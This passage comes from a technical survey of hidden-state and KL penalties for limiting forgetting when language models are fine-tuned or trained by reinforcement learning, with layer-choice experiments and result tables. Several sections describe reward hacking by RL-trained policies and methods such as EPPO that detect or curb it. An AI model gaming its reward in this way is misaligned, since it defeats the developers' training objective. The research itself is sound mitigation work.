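| KL, averaged over the original network's probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the fine-tuned network's probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2 distance between hidden activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance between hidden activations | 0.52 |
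| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the version in the second row. Both versions of KL predicted forgetting far better than hidden-state distance did. For the same amount of change in hidden states, forgetting varied by training method, whereas the results for KL fell on a single curve. The KL fit was weaker in the Qwen 2.5 3B experiments, with an R² of 0.71.

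This is evidence against hidden-state distance as a general measure of damage. However, the L2 distance between output probabilities did about as badly as the L2 distance between activations, so some of KL's advantage may come from how it weights changes rather than from being computed on outputs. The table also covers only the small image network, whose hidden layers are very different from a transformer's.

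A measure that predicts forgetting may not reduce it when used as a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation for KL. They calculated the labels that solved the digit task with the smallest possible KL, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They didn't run an equivalent test for activations.

Another of their results is more favourable to hidden states as a measure of forgetting. They took language models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and ran them on random Wikipedia paragraphs. For each model, they measured whether paragraphs with similar hidden states in the original model still had similar hidden states. The reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, where 1 means the arrangement is unchanged. The reinforcement-learning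 model also forgot less, so hidden states may carry information about forgetting that a plain L2 distance misses.

### Changes that appear only on other inputs

The case for KL is that it measures what reaches the user. A hidden change that never affects the output does no direct harm to anyone who reads the model's answers. KL also limits how much performance can fall. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives such a limit for a model that learns one task after another by reinforcement learning. If rewards on an old task span a range B and answers have up to H tokens, the average reward on that task can change by at most

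B √(H × KL / 2)

where KL is the average per token. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 100-token answers, an average KL of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 0.71, which is hardly any protection.

The formula requires KL on the old task, measured on the old model's own answers. Developers normally compute the penalty on the new task, which *RL Forgets!* notes can prevent forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task still predicted forgetting well in their experiments, but this may not hold for a behaviour that the new task never elicits.

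Hidden-state distance could help with such behaviours. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are now values at a middle layer, and that a later layer adds h₂ to h₁ only when a request is about medicine. Training on mathematics moves h₂ by 3. The output on mathematics problems stays the same, so the KL is zero and a KL penalty on that data would not oppose the change. The hidden-state penalty at the middle layer is 9 and pushes h₂ back. Without that push, a medical request with h₁ at zero would get logits of (3, −3) instead of (0, 0), and the first token's probability would rise from 50% to 99.8%.

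But if the hidden change didn't show up on mathematics problems, neither penalty would detect it. *CFA* (2026), which studies forgetting in reinforcement learning, proves a general version of this for penalties on a fixed set of inputs. If that set doesn't cover some direction in which the weights can move, a step of size t in that direction raises the penalty by at most order t³, while forgetting grows at least in proportion to t². For small steps, the penalty is therefore negligible compared with the forgetting. With both constants equal to 1 and a step of 0.01, forgetting would be at least a hundred times as large as the penalty.

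A hidden-state penalty misses fewer weight changes than a KL penalty on the same texts, provided that it includes the last layer and W is frozen. Any weight change that leaves the last hidden states unchanged then also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so KL misses every change that the hidden-state penalty misses. The drawback is that the hidden-state penalty penalises all hidden changes equally, whether they would have weakened a refusal, helped with the new task or made no difference.

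## Using the penalty inside reinforcement learning

The training texts are fixed in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes them. Updating the policy's weights therefore affects the penalty in two ways, by changing the hidden states the policy computes for a given text and by changing which texts it writes. Developers can add the penalty to the loss or subtract it from the reward, and each choice acts on only one of these effects.

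As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on the distance between its hidden states and those of its pre-RL copy. The case for doing so is based on mathematics and on experiments with related methods.

### Loss term or reward term

Write D(y) for the squared hidden-state distance between the policy and the reference model on an answer y. The average penalty is λE[D(y)], and because the policy writes the answers, the gradient of E[D(y)] has two parts:

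∇E[D(y)] = E[∇D(y)] + E[D(y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The first part comes from changes to the hidden states on a fixed answer, and the second from changes to how likely each answer is.

If the penalty is in the loss, the training code differentiates D(y) through the policy's hidden states, and the policy's weights move along

E[r(y) ∇log π(y|x)] − λE[∇D(y)]

This omits E[D(y) ∇log π(y|x)], so nothing steers the policy away from answers on which the two models differ.

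If the penalty is in the reward, the code treats D(y) as a plain number, like a score from a reward model:

E[(r(y) − λD(y)) ∇log π(y|x)]

This omits E[∇D(y)]. The update favours answers for which the two models have similar hidden states, but it doesn't directly reduce the distance between those states on any answer.

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B equally often, both earn a reward of 1, their squared distances are 4 and 1, and λ is 0.1. Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.9, so the policy learns to write B more often. Its hidden states on A can stay as far from the reference model's as before, which matters if a later prompt leads the policy to write A again. If the penalty is instead added to the loss, it pushes the hidden states toward the reference model's on both answers, twice as strongly on A, and has no direct effect on how often the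 policy writes each one.

The loss term is better for preserving internal computation. The reward term is easier to add because any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. Developers could use both to get the full gradient.

When the penalty is part of the reward, GRPO can cancel or magnify it, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group have drifted equally, the subtraction cancels the penalty. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty, and the division magnifies those differences. For example, four answers with a penalty of 0.001 and four with 0.002 get scores of +1 and −1 respectively, and they would get the same scores if λ were a hundred times larger.

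Developers face the same choice with the KL penalty. As *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains, PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it as a separate term. The reward version omits the gradient of D(y), which for KL is log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). That gradient is ∇log π(y|x), which averages to zero over the policy's own answers because their probabilities always add up to 1, so the reward version loses nothing on average. For the same reason, the plain log ratio would be useless as a loss term.

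GRPO therefore uses a different estimate, ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) differentiates this estimate as part of the loss. The estimate still averages to KL(π ‖ π₀), but on fresh samples its gradient averages to the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π). This swapped divergence penalises the policy more for dropping tokens that the reference model favoured.

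A hidden-state loss term has less sampling noise than a KL estimate based on one token per position. In the earlier three-word example, the recorded value was well above the true KL for one token and well below it for another. A hidden-state distance doesn't vary this way once the text is fixed. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *OPRD* for a method that trains one model to match another's hidden states. An exact KL over the whole vocabulary would also avoid this noise, but it uses more memory. Putting the hidden-state penalty in the reward brings sampling noise back, because the gradient then depends on which answers the policy sampled.

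### What changes when the policy writes the text

At the first step the policy is identical to the reference model, so it generates the answers the reference model would have generated. Later it may generate answers that the reference model would almost never have produced. The reference model's hidden states for those answers show only how it processes the text, except that at the last layer they also encode its prediction of the next token. So if the policy has learned a new way to set out a proof, the penalty pulls it at every token towards the reference model's prediction.

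The size of the penalty is also hard to interpret because the texts keep changing. Suppose the distance is 1 on one kind of answer and 5 on another, and the policy writes them 90% and 10% of the time, so the average is 1.4. If the policy shifts to 99% and 1%, the average falls to 1.04, even though its hidden states on both kinds of answer have not changed. Developers who want to track internal drift therefore need to measure it on a fixed set of texts as well.

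On-policy samples also stop covering behaviour that the policy abandons. If refusals fall from 5% of answers to 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 answers contains about one refusal instead of 50, so the penalty has very little text with which to preserve the hidden states behind refusing. A KL penalty on the same samples has this weakness too. Adding a fixed set of refusals, as in the supervised experiments of Azarbal and colleagues, would ensure that the penalty still covers them.

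Drift can also vary within an answer. Yang and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-distill, with JustRL, which other developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. They ran both models on answers written by R1-distill and measured the cosine similarity of the last-layer hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity averaged 0.954 over whole answers and stayed above 0.97 over the first 1,600 tokens, but averaged only 0.917 over the last 50. For vectors of equal length, these averages correspond to squared distances of about 9% of the squared length for whole answers and 17% for the endings. In an answer of several thousand tokens, a penalty averaged over all tokens gives little weight to the last 50, where the drift is greatest.

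### A frozen reference or a moving one

PPO and many GRPO runs already keep the policy near a second reference, the policy that collected the current batch of answers, which changes with each batch. They take several gradient steps on each batch and use clipping to keep those steps from going too far. Clipping stops rewarding further changes in a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

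A moving reference keeps single updates small but doesn't limit total drift, so only a frozen reference can preserve what the model had before reinforcement learning. If each of 500 batches moves a hidden state by 0.1 in the same direction, the squared distance from a moving reference is at most 0.01 each time, while the squared distance from a frozen reference reaches 2,500 by the end.

A penalty towards a moving reference helps keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which networks were trained from scratch using GRPO with a KL penalty towards the policy that collected the batch. Without the penalty, training collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

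Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, applied the same idea to hidden activations. They trained small networks with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. As training went on, the inputs to the neurons in the last hidden layer grew, many neurons stopped responding, and the activations varied along fewer directions. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks.

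Clipping limits changes separately for each situation the agent meets. Once activations for different situations point in nearly the same direction, it does not stop an update for one from also changing the action probabilities in the others. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) therefore adds a loss term equal to the squared distance between the current network's activations and those of the network that collected the batch. It uses the values before the activation function, because a neuron that has stopped responding passes back no gradient.

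"No Representation, No Trust" didn't tune the coefficient of its penalty, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), but set it to a power of ten that made the term about as large as the PPO objective. With PFO, more neurons stayed active, the representation used more directions, and the policy exceeded the clipping range by less. The collapses also disappeared in Phoenix and NameThisGame, the two Atari games the paper highlights.

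This shows that a hidden-state loss term can work inside PPO and even make training more stable. It provides little evidence about whether the term preserves earlier abilities, since these agents started from random weights and had none. The networks also lacked the normalisation layers that transformers have, so the same collapse may not occur in language models.

PFO would have no effect in training runs that take only one gradient step per batch. At that step the policy is still identical to the one that collected the batch, so the distance and its gradient are both zero. A penalty on distance from a frozen reference does have an effect after the first update, because the policy then differs from the reference.

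Keeping the policy close to both the starting model and the current policy can restrict it too much. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that standard PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around each, and that this overlap shrinks as the current policy moves away from the starting model. They replaced the usual KL penalty with a weighted average of two KL penalties, with weight α on the starting model and 1 − α on the current policy. This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two policies, π₀^α π_t^(1−α), rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. In a test on helpfulness, a judge model preferred answers from their two versions over those from standard PPO 59% and 60% of the time.

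Hidden-state distances combine in a similar way:

α‖h − h₀‖² + (1 − α)‖h − h_t‖² = ‖h − m‖² + constant

where m = αh₀ + (1 − α)h_t. The two penalties together therefore pull the hidden state towards a point on the line between the frozen and the moving reference. At the last layer, if W stays fixed and there is no normalisation, m produces the same blend of the two models' logits. This gives next-token probabilities proportional to p₀^α p_t^(1−α), a token-by-token version of He and colleagues' blend.

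Developers can also update the reference model only occasionally. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the KL reference during training helped on a summarisation task and led to policies that the reward model scored more accurately. With a hidden-state penalty, each reset would also make all the internal drift so far, including any damage, part of the new baseline.

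### Related methods on language models

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, describe a method close to adding this penalty to the reward. They define a hidden state's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and a layer's energy loss as its input's energy minus its output's, averaged over the tokens of an answer. During PPO with a reward model, the last layer's energy loss rose steadily in several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and rose most in answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, subtracts from the reward the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the starting model's stored energy loss for the same prompt.

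EPPO's energy penalty is a much looser constraint than a hidden-state penalty. For example, the hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same energy but are at a squared distance of 8. EPPO also compares two different texts, because the stored value comes from the starting model's own answer. The researchers credit EPPO's success to this looseness, which leaves the policy freer than a KL penalty does. A last-layer hidden-state penalty restricts the policy more than a KL penalty does.

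With Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers to those of PPO with a KL penalty on all four test sets. On helpfulness questions, it preferred EPPO's answers 59% of the time and PPO's 11%, with the rest ties. The gap was smaller with Mistral 7B, at 36% to 34% on harmlessness questions. The results suggest that internal measurements can help against reward hacking, but they don't show that keeping whole hidden states in place would help.

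*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that measures distance inside the reward model instead of the policy. Reward-hacked answers were outliers there, far from the starting model's typical answers, and the method penalises such outliers during reinforcement learning. Because the distance depends on the policy only through the text it writes, putting the penalty in the reward omits none of its gradient, but the penalty can't preserve anything inside the policy.

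OPRD uses almost the same formula as a hidden-state penalty, but for the opposite purpose. Yang and colleagues started with R1-distill and trained it towards JustRL, its descendant after reinforcement learning. R1-distill wrote answers to mathematics problems, both models processed them, and the loss was the mean squared difference between their hidden states at all 28 layers, over the last 2,000 tokens. There was no reward. The frozen model was the destination, not the starting point. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems:

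| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distill before training | 32.9% | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| trained with KL on the sampled token | 42.3% | 33.5% | 77.0% |
| trained with KL on the 16 likeliest tokens | 47.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% |
| trained with hidden-state distance | 49.8% | 34.6% | 79.1% |
| JustRL (the target) | 50.8% | 35.6% | 79.5% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the lead over the better KL method is less than one problem on both. But the gain over the starting model is large, which shows that a hidden-state loss on a model's own samples can improve the model without making training unstable.

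The last-layer hidden states of R1-distill and JustRL had a cosine similarity of 0.954, yet JustRL solved 18 percentage points more of the AIME 2024 problems. A fairly small change in hidden states can therefore account for most of what reinforcement learning taught the model, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that change could also prevent the learning.

In *PR-OPD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the published experiment closest to a direct test. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO to do household tasks in a text-based game and to shop on a simulated website. After each attempt, the policy wrote a short list of lessons and processed its own answers again with those lessons in the prompt. At every layer, a loss term then pulled the hidden states computed without the lessons towards those computed with them. The objective could also include a KL penalty for diverging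 from a frozen model.

This method adds a hidden-state loss term to GRPO on a language model, but the target is the current policy with a hint, so the target changes with every update. Training used the term only for the last 30 or 50 of 150 updates. A small trainable network also transformed the hidden states before the comparison, which let them follow the target without copying it.

Success on the shopping task rose from 55.5% with GRPO alone to 67.2% for one model, and from 43.0% to 57.0% for the other. The gains on the household tasks were under 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 128 test episodes. Here too, the hidden-state term helped the model learn something new, so the experiment shows only that such a term can be used alongside GRPO.

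In one of their tests, adding the lessons to the prompt raised shopping success from 42.2% to 56.2%. In a separate measurement on the household tasks, it changed the hidden states of over 80% of answer tokens but the probabilities of fewer than a quarter. A KL penalty would hardly register most of these changes, whereas a hidden-state penalty would discourage them, even though they were useful in this case.

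### How far reinforcement learning moves hidden states by itself

The penalty matters less if reinforcement learning barely moves the hidden states without it. Several comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning moves them much less than supervised fine-tuning does, at least when the reward comes from automatic checks.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning rotated the set of directions that a model's features occupy. The rotation was consistently small after reinforcement learning and substantially larger after supervised fine-tuning. The effect of a small weight change on the outputs also stayed nearly the same, so a linear approximation around the original weights described the trained model well.

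*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared individual features and found a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning created many features that hardly existed in the base model and erased others, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes. Elcock and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning shifted several internal directions for alignment concepts and reduced the separation between examples with and without each concept. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty largely preserved the directions and the separation, and the effects of supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty were in between.

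*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed one model through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training using a sparse autoencoder, which represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. The changes built up gradually, and about ten features accounted for much of the total. The features that grew stronger mostly related to formatting and the structure of reasoning, such as how an answer sets out its steps.

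If drift is this small, a λ taken from a supervised experiment may have almost no effect in reinforcement learning, because the penalty's pull on a hidden state is proportional to how far that state has moved. Raising λ would strengthen the penalty, but mostly on the few features that had moved, which may be the ones the model needs for the task.

Most of this evidence comes from rewards that are checked automatically. Miao and colleagues saw energy loss rise steadily during PPO with learned reward models, which suggests that internal drift can be more of a concern in that setting. Over-optimisation is also most common there. A direct test of the penalty would therefore be more informative with a learned reward model than on mathematics problems alone.

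Such a test would also have to account for W, the unembedding matrix. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked how quickly each part of a model approached its final weights during reinforcement learning and found that W did so fastest. Training W alone before the rest of the model sped up learning. Because a hidden-state penalty doesn't measure changes to W, developers would have to freeze W or also keep a KL penalty.

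## Which layers to anchor

### How far each anchor reaches

A hidden-state penalty can apply to one layer, several, or all of them. The gradient from a penalty on one layer reaches only that layer and the ones before it, so the choice of layers determines which weights the penalty constrains.

With several anchors, more of them constrain the weights near the input than the weights near the output. Suppose a 28-layer model has anchors at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A change to the weights in layer 3 can raise the distance at all five anchors, while a change in layer 23 can raise it only at layer 25.

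A single anchor at the last layer sends gradients to every layer's weights, but it constrains only the layers' combined effect. The last hidden state is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added. Suppose training makes layer 10 add 2 more in some direction and layer 20 add 2 less, and no other layer responds to that direction. The squared distance from the reference model is then 4 at layers 10 to 19 and zero from layer 20 onwards, so a last-layer penalty does not penalise the change.

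The two changes may not cancel on other text. If layer 20 makes its correction only on mathematics problems, the extra 2 will reach the output on all other text. A last-layer penalty computed on mathematics problems can't detect this, but an anchor at layer 15 would.

### Where hidden states drift most

Each layer adds to the same vector, so an early change usually persists at later layers. Suppose training a 32-layer model changes what each layer adds by 0.1, always in the same direction. The hidden state then moves by 0.1 at layer 1 and by 3.2 at layer 32. If the penalty adds up the squared distances at all 32 layers, the last eight account for 57% of the total and the first eight for 2%. If the changes point in unrelated directions instead, the shares are 43% and 7%.

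The norm of hidden states also grows with depth, which adds to the imbalance. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (2026) says that growth of several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers is common. If the norm grows by a factor of 4.4, a 10% change in a hidden state adds about 19 times as much to the squared distance near the output as near the input.

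Supervised fine-tuning shows the same pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. In OLMo2 32B, which has 64 layers, the average hidden state moved by less than 1 at most layers, but the shift rose steeply over the last five and passed 12. In an unweighted sum of squared distances, the last layer alone could therefore contribute more than the first 59 together.

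Larger hidden-state norms don't fully explain this. Zhao and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that had similar hidden states before training still do afterwards. CKA doesn't depend on the overall size of the hidden states and equals 1 when their arrangement is unchanged. It stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest CKA changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers in all four models it examined.

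How much the upper layers drift depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) varied the rank of the weight update, which limits how many independent directions the update can use. As the rank rose, the upper layers drifted further on sentiment and grammar tasks, but stayed close to the original on tasks that involve judging whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing.

The smaller drift in reinforcement learning also seems to be greatest near the output. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The researchers standardised the activations first, so larger hidden-state norms are unlikely to explain the difference.

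These late changes made up much of what the model had learned. When the researchers added the features that training had strengthened to the base model's hidden states at layer 27, its accuracy under strict formatting rules rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning itself. A strong penalty on the last layer would have opposed these changes directly, whereas an anchor in the middle of the network would have left the later layers freer to make them.

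*PRISM* (2026) found that reinforcement learning barely changed the hidden states of three models, with CKA between the states before and after it above 0.998 at every layer. An earlier training stage on more specialised data had changed them much more, and the layers that changed most differed between models. The comparison used hidden states averaged over each text, so it could miss changes at only a few tokens.

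An unweighted sum over layers is likely to mostly penalise changes in the late layers, because hidden states get longer and changes build up with depth. Scaling each layer's features to the same length before comparing them, as the original LDIFS does, corrects for the longer hidden states but not for the build-up of changes. Developers who want early layers to count equally would also have to give them larger weights.

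### LDIFS and several depths of an image model

Mukhoti and colleagues developed LDIFS for models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. They used supervised training to fine-tune all the weights of CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector. They did this separately for ten classification tasks, including ones on satellite photographs, car models and house numbers.

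Linear probes were used to test whether the encoder could still recognise things outside its new task. Comparing its image vectors with CLIP's caption vectors would have been misleading, because fine-tuning can shift the image vectors out of line with the captions without destroying the information in them. For each of the other datasets, a simple linear classifier was trained on the frozen encoder's output vectors before and after fine-tuning, and a fall in accuracy counted as forgetting.

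The idea for LDIFS came from testing existing methods. L2-SP, which penalises changes to the weights, generally caused less forgetting than the other four methods tested. The features of encoders trained with L2-SP first moved away from the original features and later came part of the way back, while those of encoders trained with the other methods kept moving away. This suggested that keeping features close to the original was what limited forgetting, so LDIFS penalises feature distance directly, at five points spread through the network.

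The table gives the average change in accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. For all three columns, the researchers trained the output classifier alone first, then the whole encoder.

| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
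| Stanford Cars | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |
| Mean over all ten tasks | −2.59 | +0.29 | +0.86 |

LDIFS prevented most of the forgetting and often improved accuracy on the other datasets, with little loss on the new task. Its lead over L2-SP was small, averaging about 0.6 points over ten tasks and reaching at most 2.17 points, on EuroSAT. L2-SP did better on Stanford Cars and CIFAR-100. So most of the benefit came from staying close to the original model in some way, and measuring closeness in features added a little more.

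The result held for other image models. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned nine encoders on ImageNet, every one forgot least with LDIFS, though LDIFS didn't always eliminate forgetting. For one encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, accuracy on other datasets fell by 0.94 points with LDIFS, compared with 3.03 with L2-SP and 4.36 without a penalty.

In another experiment, CLIP was trained on three tasks in a row, starting with house numbers. By the end, accuracy on house numbers had fallen by 6.46 points without a penalty, 3.21 with less-forgetting learning (a 2016 method that penalises changes only to the last layer's features), and 0.41 with LDIFS. This is some evidence that the earlier layers matter, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

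A more direct test, again on satellite photographs, compared LDIFS with a version that penalised only the last layer. The last-layer version was much worse at preserving accuracy on other datasets. Its features at the five depths also drifted further from the original, which is unsurprising because it didn't penalise four of them.

The result is easy to explain if changes inside the network can cancel out on satellite photographs but not on other pictures. For example, training might alter a middle-layer feature that later layers use to recognise traffic signs but ignore in satellite photographs. A last-layer penalty computed on satellite photographs wouldn't discourage this change, but a middle-layer penalty would if the feature is active in those photographs.

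However, the last-layer version may also have had a weaker penalty. LDIFS limits how much each depth can add to the distance, so if λ stayed the same, removing four of the five depths cut the largest possible penalty by 80%. A fair test would use a larger λ for the last-layer version and cover more than one fine-tuning task.

### ANCHOR and the last layer of a reward model

Le and colleagues reached a different conclusion about layers in a setting closer to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested whether their reward models generalised to preference data from other sources.

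The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, a small model was trained on half of the training data, using the dataset's own preference labels. It then labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small and large models were either Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters or Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. All training used LoRA.

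The researchers tested each large model on its own dataset and on the other two of the same kind, without any further training. They reported how many percentage points more accurate it was than the small model that had taught it. In one setting, with Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, they compared ANCHOR with other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point:

| Method | HelpSteer3 (training data) | Anthropic Helpful (unseen) | UltraFeedback (unseen) |
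|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Averaging the weights with the original | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| LoRA with rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR, last layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

These gains are relative to the small teacher. Compared with training the same large model without a penalty, ANCHOR gained 6.73 points on Anthropic Helpful and 3.13 on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would get 50%, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. A model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels instead of the small model's labels scored about the same there, at 61.0%.

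ANCHOR beat early stopping and smaller LoRA on all three datasets, so its benefit doesn't come just from training less. Its advantage over L2-SP is less clear, since L2-SP did better on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues also tried L2-SP at two other strengths. At the weakest strength, L2-SP gained an average of 6.87 points (6.16 on Anthropic Helpful and 7.58 on UltraFeedback), compared with 8.06 for ANCHOR. That difference of about 1 point is small, given that it comes from a single training dataset and model family.

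This setting is also unusually favourable to ANCHOR. Across all 24 tests on unseen datasets, ANCHOR improved accuracy over plain training by about 1 point on average and reduced it in at least five. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%, below the small teacher's accuracy. Preserving hidden states can't help much if the reference model's features don't suit the new data, or if the training and test datasets reward different things.

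Two further tests suggest that the improvement is real where it occurs. Le and colleagues froze the hidden states of the HelpSteer3 models and trained linear probes on them to predict the dataset's own preference labels. On all three helpfulness datasets, the probes were 0.9 to 4.9 points more accurate with ANCHOR than with plain training. They also had reward models choose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained with ANCHOR picked the top answer 2.2 points more often on average than models trained without a penalty.

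For the layer test, they moved the anchor from the last layer to two layers halfway and three-quarters of the way up. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the gain over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful fell from 8.19 to 4.42 points, while the gain on UltraFeedback rose slightly, from 7.93 to 8.22. They repeated the test with Qwen models and two training datasets. The table gives accuracy in each case:

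| Model and training data | Test data | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 76.17% | 77.60% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 57.38% | 61.15% |
| | UltraFeedback | 72.11% | 71.82% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 77.64% | 77.84% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 65.05% | 65.22% |
| | HelpSteer3 | 69.01% | 70.49% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.05% | 76.07% |
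| | Anthropic Helpful | 55.43% | 56.82% |
| | UltraFeedback | 71.73% | 72.11% |

The last layer did better in eight of nine comparisons, by about 1 point on average over all nine. Several of the differences are no larger than the usual variation between training runs, which was often around half a point or more. The evidence favours the last layer for this kind of reward model, but mostly because of one large difference.

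The test may also have disadvantaged the middle layers, because Le and colleagues used the same λ at both positions. Hidden states in the middle of the network usually have smaller norms and drift less, so the penalty is weaker there.

### Every layer of a robot-control model

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* describes anchoring every layer, the broadest choice. The researchers took a model that processes images and text and trained it to control a robot by imitating recorded demonstrations. Robots trained with this kind of supervised learning often repeat memorised movements instead of following new instructions. In one real-world test, a robot trained to pick up a green mug still picked it up in 90% of trials when told to pick up a pink one.

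The main model included a 24-layer language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which the researchers trained with LoRA. The penalty was the mean squared difference between its hidden states and those of a frozen copy, across all image and text tokens and all layers. A separate network produced the robot's movements.

They tested the trained models in simulation on two benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions, replaces objects and swaps their positions. LIBERO-Plus changes things such as the lighting, the camera angle and the robot's starting pose. The table gives average success rates:

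| Training method | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 55.8% | 71.3% |
| LoRA with rank 32 instead of 64 | 60.0% | 80.4% |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Trained update scaled down to 90% | 61.8% | 85.0% |
| Weight decay on the LoRA matrices | 62.4% | 85.6% |
| MAPS, a penalty on changes to the weights | 64.9% | 86.3% |
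| Hidden-state penalty at all 24 layers | 68.1% | 87.3% |

The hidden-state penalty beat plain training by 7.1 and 2.2 points, and MAPS by 3.2 and 1.0 points. MAPS constrains the layers that process images more tightly than those closer to the robot's actions. Freezing the language model did far worse than any other method in the table, so the model needed to change to learn the task.

Without the penalty, the language model's hidden states for text drifted further from the original at each successive layer, with CKA falling to 0.34 at layer 24. This drift is much greater than any Zhao and colleagues found after ordinary supervised fine-tuning of language models, probably because robot control is so different from the model's original task. With the penalty, CKA averaged 0.95 across the layers.

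The full method adds another training objective, which teaches the model to name the direction the robot is about to move. It reached 71.9% on LIBERO-PRO and 90.3% on LIBERO-Plus, and in the pink mug test the robot picked up the right mug every time. The real-world tests all used both objectives, so they don't show how much the hidden-state penalty contributed.

The experiment didn't compare different sets of layers, so it doesn't show that all 24 anchors were necessary. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) suggests that fewer might be enough. In a different robot-control model, fine-tuning mainly changed the final third of the layers and left the earlier ones largely intact. The type of output network affected the late layers more than the choice of training tasks did.

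### Why the layer tests seem to disagree

The tests of LDIFS and ANCHOR seem to give opposite advice, but they compared different things:

| | LDIFS | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | last layer alone against five depths | last layer alone against two middle layers |
| Better choice | five depths | last layer, in eight of nine comparisons |
| Training | all the encoder's weights | LoRA |
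| What reads the last layer in the test | a new classifier for each dataset | the same output layer as in training |
| What the test measures | recognising unrelated pictures | judging answers from another source |

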